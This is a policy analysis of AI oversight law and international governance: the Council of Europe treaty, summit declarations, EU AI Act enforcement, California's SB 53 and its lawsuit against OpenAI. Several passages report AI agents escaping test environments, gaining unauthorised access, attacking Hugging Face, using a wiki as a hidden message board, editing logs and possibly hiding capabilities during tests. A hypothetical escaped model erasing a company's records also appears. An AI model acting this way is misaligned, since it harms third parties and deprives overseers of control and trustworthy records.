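Article 8 of the Council of Europe's text (2024) requires each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists audits, certification, technical standards and supervisory authorities as ways to provide this oversight, and only encourages states to include human oversight. A country could probably comply with Article 8 by auditing its welfare software every year, even if nobody supervised the software day to day.

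Articles 14 and 15 offer more to individuals. Suppose a ministry's software recommends refusing someone a disability benefit, and an official signs the refusal. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. The treaty applies even though an official signed the refusal, because Article 14, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, also covers decisions that AI has only "substantially informed". However, each state decides what "substantially informed" means and which effects on human rights are significant.

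Article 15 also requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights". The Explanatory Report's example is human oversight, which can mean review by a person before or after the decision. The report also recommends, where appropriate, built-in limits like those in the AI Act's recitals, and competent, trained overseers with authority, as in Article 26 of that Act.

### How human oversight dropped out of the text

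Early drafts of the AI Framework Convention were much stronger. *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) reports that the first draft, of June 2022, included a right to human review of decisions that AI took or substantially informed, and in some cases the option of dealing with a person instead of a machine. The right to review was gone by July 2023, and the option of dealing with a person was gone by December 2023. Negotiators kept a bracketed mention of the importance of human review until the final reading, then deleted it.

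The drafting group met in private, so no public record explains the deletions. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement, and that European governments gave way to win signatures from outside Europe. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also concludes from the available negotiating documents that the level of protection fell.

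The Explanatory Report recommends human oversight with the word "should" and states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so it does not restore the lost duty. A court could still use it to clarify what "safeguards" means in Article 15.

Amoroso thinks a duty of human oversight exists anyway, because human rights law already obliges states to protect people from violations. On this argument, AI systems make strange errors that a person would not, so a person should be there to catch them. This is a good argument for having some safeguard but a weaker one for human oversight in particular, because it relies on a person being able to prevent or limit most of these errors. Experiments on human reviewers give little support for that unless the reviewers work under good conditions. Amoroso accepts that oversight depends on design, competence and the organisation around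 it, so a state that accepted the argument would have to test its reviewers as well as appoint them.

### Companies, defence and research

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which represents national parliaments, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies.

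States must declare which option they have chosen. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU declared that it will apply the principles by implementing its AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute. Its compliance therefore depends heavily on a law whose oversight duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027.

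The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law. The treaty exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For example, it would plausibly cover a developer's test of agents if the test could give them access to a hospital's patient records.

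### Signed by 21, ratified by one

Albania became the treaty's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The others include Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May, and by late October no other signatory had done so.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so at least three of the next four ratifications have to come from members. Once these conditions are met, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027, and it would have bound only the five that had ratified.

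Once in force, the treaty will rely mostly on persuasion. Each party must report on its progress within two years to a conference of all the parties, which can make recommendations. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the treaty creates no court of its own. Each party must also have an independent body with enough power and expertise to check compliance at home. The benefit applicant would therefore depend on her country's law and institutions.

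### What the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the UN ask for

The OECD's principles contain the clearest demand for controllability of any non-binding text. Since their revision in May 2024, they have called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission an AI system if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Decommissioning means withdrawing the system for good, which goes further than the stop button in the EU's Article 14. The revised principles also call for safeguards, such as human oversight, to address misuse and uses the developer did not intend. But they apply to "AI actors" in general, so a developer and its customer could each expect the other to build the override.

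UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation is more concerned with responsibility. It says people may choose to rely on AI but remain accountable for the result. A person should make the final decision when the outcome is hard to reverse or may involve life and death, and as a rule nobody should cede life-and-death decisions to AI. A hospital could let software sort scans by urgency, but a doctor would have to decide whether to withdraw treatment. All 193 member states at the time, including China, adopted the text. The United States was not then a member.

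In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under its Hiroshima Process. The code's eleven actions include testing models before and after release, reporting their limits publicly and sharing information about incidents. The risks it lists include models that copy themselves or train other models. It has no express provision for developers to be able to shut a model down.

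The OECD has run a voluntary reporting scheme for the code since February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. About 20 organisations had taken part by autumn 2025. The scheme makes it easier to compare companies' accounts of their own practices, but a company that wants to hide its practices can decline to take part.

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in March 2024, proposed by the United States, that encourages human oversight of automated decisions. It mentions review, human alternatives and effective redress. A second resolution that July, proposed by China, is about helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Only the Security Council can impose duties on all UN members, and the United States and China can each veto such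 a measure.

### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

The AI summits have produced a separate series of non-binding declarations. The table also includes two statements from autumn 2026 that dealt directly with control but were not summit declarations.

| Text | What it contains on control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Human oversight is among the issues to address | Signed | Signed |
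| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | A model's ability to evade human oversight could pose severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | AI should be human-centric, safe and trustworthy | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | AI should be secure and trustworthy, with voluntary measures | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Independent testing, shared incident reports and a possible international institution | Did not sign | Did not sign |
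| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing | Did not sign | Did not sign |

In the two texts that both countries signed, they committed to very little. At Bletchley, governments recognised only that "appropriate human oversight" was one of many matters that "needs to be addressed", as quoted by Computer Weekly.

The Seoul summit was more ambitious. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories of a statement that frontier AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The signatories also planned to agree on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be too severe. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they might set these thresholds by considering a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how people might foreseeably misuse it. The next summit,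 in Paris, set no such thresholds.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, and that it contains no shared risk limits. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Its promise of shutdown mechanisms revives part of a duty in a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but without common limits, each company decides for itself when to use them.

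### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below that level.

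Companies have kept the first promise better than the last. By METR's count, twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments months earlier, when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Google is also one of four developers that, by the Future of Life Institute's count, have weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

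This pattern is unsurprising. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, and publishing one takes little effort. A promise to stop development matters only when stopping would be expensive, and the company judges when the promise applies.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others.

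The panel's members serve in a personal capacity. They publish an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and can add shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Military AI is outside their mandate. The panel cannot inspect laboratories, demand documents or set rules, so it depends on what companies and researchers disclose. The United States still opposed the panel, and joined Paraguay in voting against the members when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two in February 2026.

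The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report chiefly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also warns that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. An annual report is badly suited to that problem. The panel partly addresses it with briefs, such as the one it published on the OpenAI incident in September instead of waiting for the next report.

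The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the second will be in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue gives countries without frontier developers a place to be heard, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

The panel's independence is in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published by the British news site Byline Times, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. The Assembly's terms require members to disclose such conflicts, but disclosure does not remove them.

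It is hard to tell how such ties would influence the panel. They could make members lenient towards the companies, although the September brief criticised OpenAI's basic security. They could also lead members to emphasise loss of control, because some early backers of OpenAI and Anthropic also fund research on AI catastrophes and might want that risk to get more attention. Neither possibility shows that a particular finding is wrong, and outsiders can check the panel's evidence. But the panel has no legal powers, so its influence depends largely on its credibility. The UN would do well to publish each member's funding and disclose which members withdraw from work on which companies.

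Critics might also point out that the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, one of the research groups that support the Paris Call. Scientists are entitled to political views, but his link to the call makes it harder to present the panel as never prescribing policy.

### The September 2026 call for control

On 21 September 2026, the day the panel published its brief, a group of leaders issued a joint statement. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and refers to AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders made three demands:

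1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
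3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first demand is for companies to adopt "mandatory" tests, but only a government can make a test mandatory for a company that doesn't want it. The demand also concentrates on testing before deployment, but the incident that clearly prompted the call happened during a test, so an evaluator who examined the finished model would have started after the break-in. The second demand would have been more useful in that case, if "serious" incidents included those in which nobody was hurt.

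The third is worded cautiously. States would only explore the idea, and the institution would "enable" verification, which might mean training national inspectors instead of sending its own. Convening governments after a model crosses a threshold is also very different from being able to stop its developer.

The Finnish version has signatures from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and from the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Another country may have joined overnight, or the count may include Finland twice, because its president and prime minister both signed. Other leaders can still sign the statement.

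The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. France later hosted and signed the Paris Call. The other five countries that signed it (Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) had all signed the first declaration in September, so the Paris Call added only one government.

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the signatories cannot regulate what those companies do at home. The EU has more influence than the other signatories because the AI Act applies to models that foreign companies sell there. But its support is a little awkward because the Commission's president called for stronger oversight less than two months after the EU postponed its own oversight duties for high-risk systems.

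### Why governments disagree

The American government objects most to giving an international body authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The administration believes that international bureaucracies would slow innovation and that nations should decide for themselves how to use AI.

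This objection has some force, because a body in which most members have no frontier developers could impose costs that fall mainly on others, and authoritarian governments would help write its rules. But it doesn't rule out every agreement. The United States has since opened a dialogue on AI with China, and its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting in November. The United States seems to prefer negotiating directly with the countries that matter most, in arrangements it can leave when it likes.

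China supports a larger role for the UN and also wants a new organisation. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised giving developing countries access to technology and coordinating rules and standards. It appeals to governments that fear being excluded from AI's benefits, and it would also give China influence over the agenda. The proposal did not centre on letting foreign inspectors into laboratories, so a government could support it without accepting any check on its own developers.

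Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he hoped to broker a global agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. Neither of those governments joined the September call. A G20 agreement would cover far more of the industry than the call does, but it would need their consent.

### The case for verification

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow frontier development if risks outpace human oversight, according to Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*. Others want to go further and have called for a global moratorium (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

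Either plan would need verification, because a country that slows down loses out if its rival secretly carries on. Suppose a government assigns a value of 10 to both countries holding back, 7 to racing alone, 4 to both racing, and 0 to holding back while the other races. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps its promise. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Inspections could raise *p* above that level by making it hard to cheat in secret.

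If the government valued racing alone at 12 instead of 7, it would race no matter how much it trusted its rival. Inspections would then help only if they also led to a penalty large enough to deter cheating. People who disagree about an agency are therefore partly disagreeing about how much a country would gain from winning the race. People who expect the winner to lose control of its own systems put a low value on winning, so they tend to be more optimistic about a deal.

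Supporters of international AI monitoring often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The closest equivalent in AI would be counting advanced chips and monitoring large data centres. These data centres are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so monitoring could reveal a very large training run. But it would miss software improvements that let a developer do more with the same chips, and a copied model can run almost anywhere.

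Under the September call, states would meet when models cross capability thresholds. These are harder to verify than computing power because someone has to test the model, and a model that can recognise a test might hide what it can do. The OpenAI incident showed that inspectors also could not safely rely on logs that agents can edit.

The nuclear comparison also shows how much depends on the leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the atomic agency when it began in 1957. An AI agency without the United States and China would have few frontier laboratories to inspect, but it could develop tests and train inspectors, which would save time if the two countries joined later.

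### How a non-binding text can acquire legal force

Non-binding texts can still influence binding law. The clearest example is the OECD's definition of an AI system, revised in 2023, which describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Nearly the same words appear in the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty and California's SB 53. A company covered by one of these laws therefore has a fair idea of whether its product counts as AI under the others.

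Voluntary promises can also become duties. SB 53 now requires large developers to have the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, and it penalises broken commitments. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice likewise agree to set risk levels in advance. Lawmakers probably found it easier to require what companies had already said they could do, but the resulting law may require little more than the companies had offered.

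Procurement contracts can make oversight requirements binding even in countries with no AI statute. A British hospital could copy the OECD's wording into a contract, requiring its supplier to provide a way to override, repair and decommission a diagnostic system. If the override didn't work, the hospital could sue for breach of contract. The contract wouldn't directly protect patients at other hospitals, but a supplier that has built an override for one large customer may find it cheaper to include it for everyone.

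Technical standards can also enter law through trade rules. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless the standards would be ineffective or unsuitable. An international standard on human oversight could therefore affect product rules even in countries that never signed a declaration on AI. A weak standard could do harm, because a government that wanted stricter rules might have to justify them to its trading partners.

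## Who can enforce these requirements, and where do they diverge?

The European Commission has the broadest powers over frontier models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model and order its developer to withdraw it from the EU market. California's attorney general has to ask a court for such an order. By early December 2026, no authority was known to have penalised a company for breaching a human oversight duty in an AI statute. The US president wants to override state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a bill to do so.

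### The main instruments

| Instrument | Binding? | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it | Highest penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Providers and deployers | Intended use | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | Providers | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
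| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Whoever makes the decision | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Data protection authorities and courts | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | May 2018 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Developers and AI-using operators | Use in a listed area with significant impact, or training computation | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |
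| California's SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Large frontier developers | Same as California | Attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Yes | Companies that run public services | Offering the service in mainland China | Internet regulator and other bodies | Set by other laws, such as 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for data protection breaches | August 2023 |
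| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes, but it asks businesses only to cooperate | Government and businesses | Developing or using AI | Government, through investigation and guidance | None | September 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | Only on states that ratify it | States | Activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Conference of the parties and national bodies | None | Not yet in force |

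Where the European laws give two amounts, the higher one is normally the maximum. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could therefore face an AI Act fine of up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

Suppose this company could save $50 million by skipping a safety precaution and estimated a 10% chance of paying the maximum fine. The expected fine would be $60 million in the EU, $100,000 in California and $2,000 in South Korea. Only the EU fine would make the precaution worth its cost. Lawsuits and lost customers also deter companies, and California can penalise several violations at once, but these don't make up for such a large difference in fines.

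South Korea's fine is also indirect. The ministry can fine a company for supervising a high-impact system badly only if the company disobeys an order to stop or correct the breach. The EU has a smaller gap in its fines. Article 99 of the AI Act sets the 3% fine for breaches of Articles 14 and 26 but doesn't list the impact assessment in Article 27, so each member state decides the penalty for breaching that article.

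### What the AI Office can do

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes the AI Office's four main powers over general-purpose models:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or have others do so, and require access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
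- Under Article 101 the Commission can impose fines, including for misleading answers and refused access.

An order under Article 93 usually follows a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The dialogue could produce a better remedy than an order written by officials, because the company knows the model better, but it takes time.

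"Withdraw" and "recall" come from product safety law. Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it also takes back what customers already have. A developer can do both by cutting off access from the EU if the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve every copy of a model that people have downloaded, even if ordered to.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". So far it has used milder powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that were not already in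 informal contact with the office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed the incident publicly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

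The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it does not have to rely entirely on what companies choose to report. Its limited capacity is a bigger problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each provider that received a request, and a serious evaluation of a single frontier model could occupy several staff for weeks.

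### Draft rules on proceedings

The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for some AI systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission has drafted rules for its proceedings about these systems, including rules on a company's access to the evidence against it and on how long the Commission has to act.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports both sets of provisions, but calls for more protection for outsiders who give the Commission information and for equal treatment on procedural time limits. Protecting informants is especially important for human oversight. A log can show that someone approved 500 outputs, but it may take an employee to reveal that nobody read them, and the employer might identify that employee from the file.

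### National authorities

National authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. They will be able to demand documentation, test a system, order its withdrawal and, in some cases, inspect its source code. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, Yicai reports.

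Data protection authorities already have comparable powers. They can enter a company's premises, obtain the data they need and ban the company from processing personal data. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. The dispute was about privacy and children's access, but it showed that a regulator can stop an AI service without an AI-specific law.

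### Enforcement cases so far

The clearest cases about human involvement are the Dutch ruling against Uber and the later fine, both under data protection law. No comparable case exists under an AI statute. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet, and South Korea has deferred most investigations and fines.

The case closest to loss of control is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. It relies on older law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices (the Unfair Competition Law) and against interference with rights that a community shares (public nuisance). In announcing the suit, the state argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

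Human supervision is central to California's case against OpenAI. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

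The deception claim may be easier to prove than the nuisance claim. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state would still have to show that OpenAI's public statements misled people, since disclosing some incidents doesn't necessarily imply that there were no others. For the nuisance claim, the state must connect an attack on one technology company to a danger to the public. OpenAI could answer that most of this danger has not materialised.

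The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The maximum would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users instead. The court order Bonta wants may matter more than the penalties, because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests models.

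SB 53 has led to no known penalties. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaching the law over a coding model, and another complaint followed in September. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the first complaint, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation and OpenAI said it believed it had complied. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, so a watchdog that thinks the office is too slow cannot seek them itself.

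Private online safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They face a much harder task than Bonta because they want a court to stop an entire line of work at five companies with different safety records.

### The attempt to override state laws

Pre-emption is the American term for federal law overriding state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, supporters of the ban tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general objected in a letter to Congress.

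President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws and asked federal agencies to consider national rules. It could not cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs a federal statute, a valid rule from an agency that Congress has authorised, or a court ruling to do that.

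Congress has considered two main proposals since then. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft has become law.

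For now, the federal alternative is mostly voluntary. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from Trump in October. Duball also cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

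Supporters of pre-emption argue that a model is the same product in every state and that complying with 50 different laws would slow American companies. Some critics of the industry also prefer federal rules. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. Arnold and Llerena favour stronger state reporting laws but accept that states often lack the resources and expertise to handle national security risks.

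The attorneys general answer that states must be free to use existing laws and develop new ones while the technology changes. Their letter emphasised risks to children (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The argument about children applies less to the December order, which said its proposed federal law should leave state child safety rules alone. It still matters for frontier models that the states acted when Congress did not.

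The objection to a patchwork of laws is fairly weak for frontier developers. The laws in California, New York and Illinois differ mainly in their deadlines and audits, which a company with $500 million in revenue can manage. The objection is stronger for a small company that sells hiring software in many states, since states disagree about what human review should involve.

Whether pre-emption would weaken human control depends mostly on what replaces the state laws. No state official can block a model, so the Senate draft could strengthen control even if it abolished SB 53. The House draft would replace state disclosure with federal disclosure and, for three years, prevent states from responding to the next incident. That would be a poor exchange, especially since SB 53 failed to require a report of the first major incident.

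A lawsuit over training data may affect the state laws on frontier models. California requires developers of generative AI to publish information about the data they use. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and arguing that it was unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). A federal judge refused to suspend the law. xAI appealed, and California told the appeals court that transparency served "an important governmental interest" (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

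A broad victory for xAI would threaten SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information. A narrow ruling might not affect SB 53, because it lets developers redact trade secrets and because the state's interest in preventing mass casualties is stronger than its interest in telling customers about training data.

### One accident under four regimes

Suppose that on 7 June 2027 a developer discovers that a model it is testing has escaped its test environment and erased a shipping company's booking records. The damage is $5 million, and nobody is hurt. The model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the developer plans to release it later. There is no sign that the model deceived anyone. Both companies are in whichever jurisdiction is being considered, and in the European case the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

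| | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline | Who could order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | 12 June, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, but probably not quickly |
| California | Probably nobody under SB 53 | None, but 22 June if the accident had injured someone | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| South Korea | Perhaps the science ministry | No fixed number of days in the AI Basic Act | Science ministry, if the developer broke the Act |
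| China | Nobody under the generative AI measures | None under those measures | Internet regulator or police, under cybersecurity law |

The shipping company may have to report sooner than the developer. The EU's main cybersecurity law requires companies in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. South Korea also gives online service providers 24 hours. China gives most network operators four hours to report a serious incident and gives operators of critical infrastructure one hour. Officials could therefore learn about the attack quickly without learning that an AI model carried it out, because the victim often can't tell them that and the developer may have no duty to.

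In the EU, the powers to restrict, withdraw and recall suit a model that customers can already use. An order to reduce the risk would better suit a model still being tested, because it could require the developer to suspend the test, but the AI Office could issue one only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern. The Commission can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). However, a developer that intended the model only for its own research could argue that the Act didn't apply.

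A California court can issue a temporary order within days if the state shows an urgent danger. But the attorney general has to know about the danger, and SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report it. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and he would have had to start later if the company had not disclosed it.

South Korea's ministry can order a company to suspend a violation, but an accident may not involve one. A developer that assessed the risk and followed a reasonable monitoring plan might comply with Article 32 and still lose control of its model. The ministry would then have no clear basis in the Act to order a halt, even if the next test was likely to lead to another loss of control.

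Chinese officials could probably stop an AI company's work fastest. The Cybersecurity Law lets them summon the company's managers after a serious incident, demand corrections and suspend its business if it refuses. They would not need to decide whether its model counted as "high-impact" or had deceived its developer. That flexibility is useful in an emergency, but it gives companies little protection from politically motivated orders.

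### The main divergences

Rules triggered by use and rules triggered by capability miss different systems. A company can avoid a use-based rule by describing its product's purpose narrowly. It can stay below a computing threshold by training its model more efficiently. An agent that deletes a company's customer database can fall outside both kinds of rule. The EU and South Korea use both triggers, which covers more systems but still misses some.

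On internal use, California requires the most information and the EU has the strongest powers. But the officials who receive SB 53's risk summaries have no power to act on them, and the EU's rules probably don't apply to a model that never leaves the company. A regulator with both California's information and the EU's powers would be much better placed to prevent an accident like OpenAI's.

The exemptions for defence and security also differ: the EU's depends on a system's purpose, while SB 53's depends on who is acting. In the EU, a general-purpose model that its developer sells to both armies and businesses therefore remains subject to Article 55. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", according to the California State Assembly analysis. If a federal agency lawfully used a frontier model for a cyber operation that went out of control,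 the damage might not count under that definition, although it could if a company made the same mistake with the same model.

Article 55 sets a fixed duty to reduce risk, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their plans and keep to them. A European official can therefore argue that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, but a Californian official enforcing SB 53 usually has to show that the developer lied, failed to make a required report or broke its own commitments. This may help explain why Bonta turned to consumer and nuisance law, which lets a court consider whether OpenAI's conduct was acceptable as well as whether it matched the company's documents.
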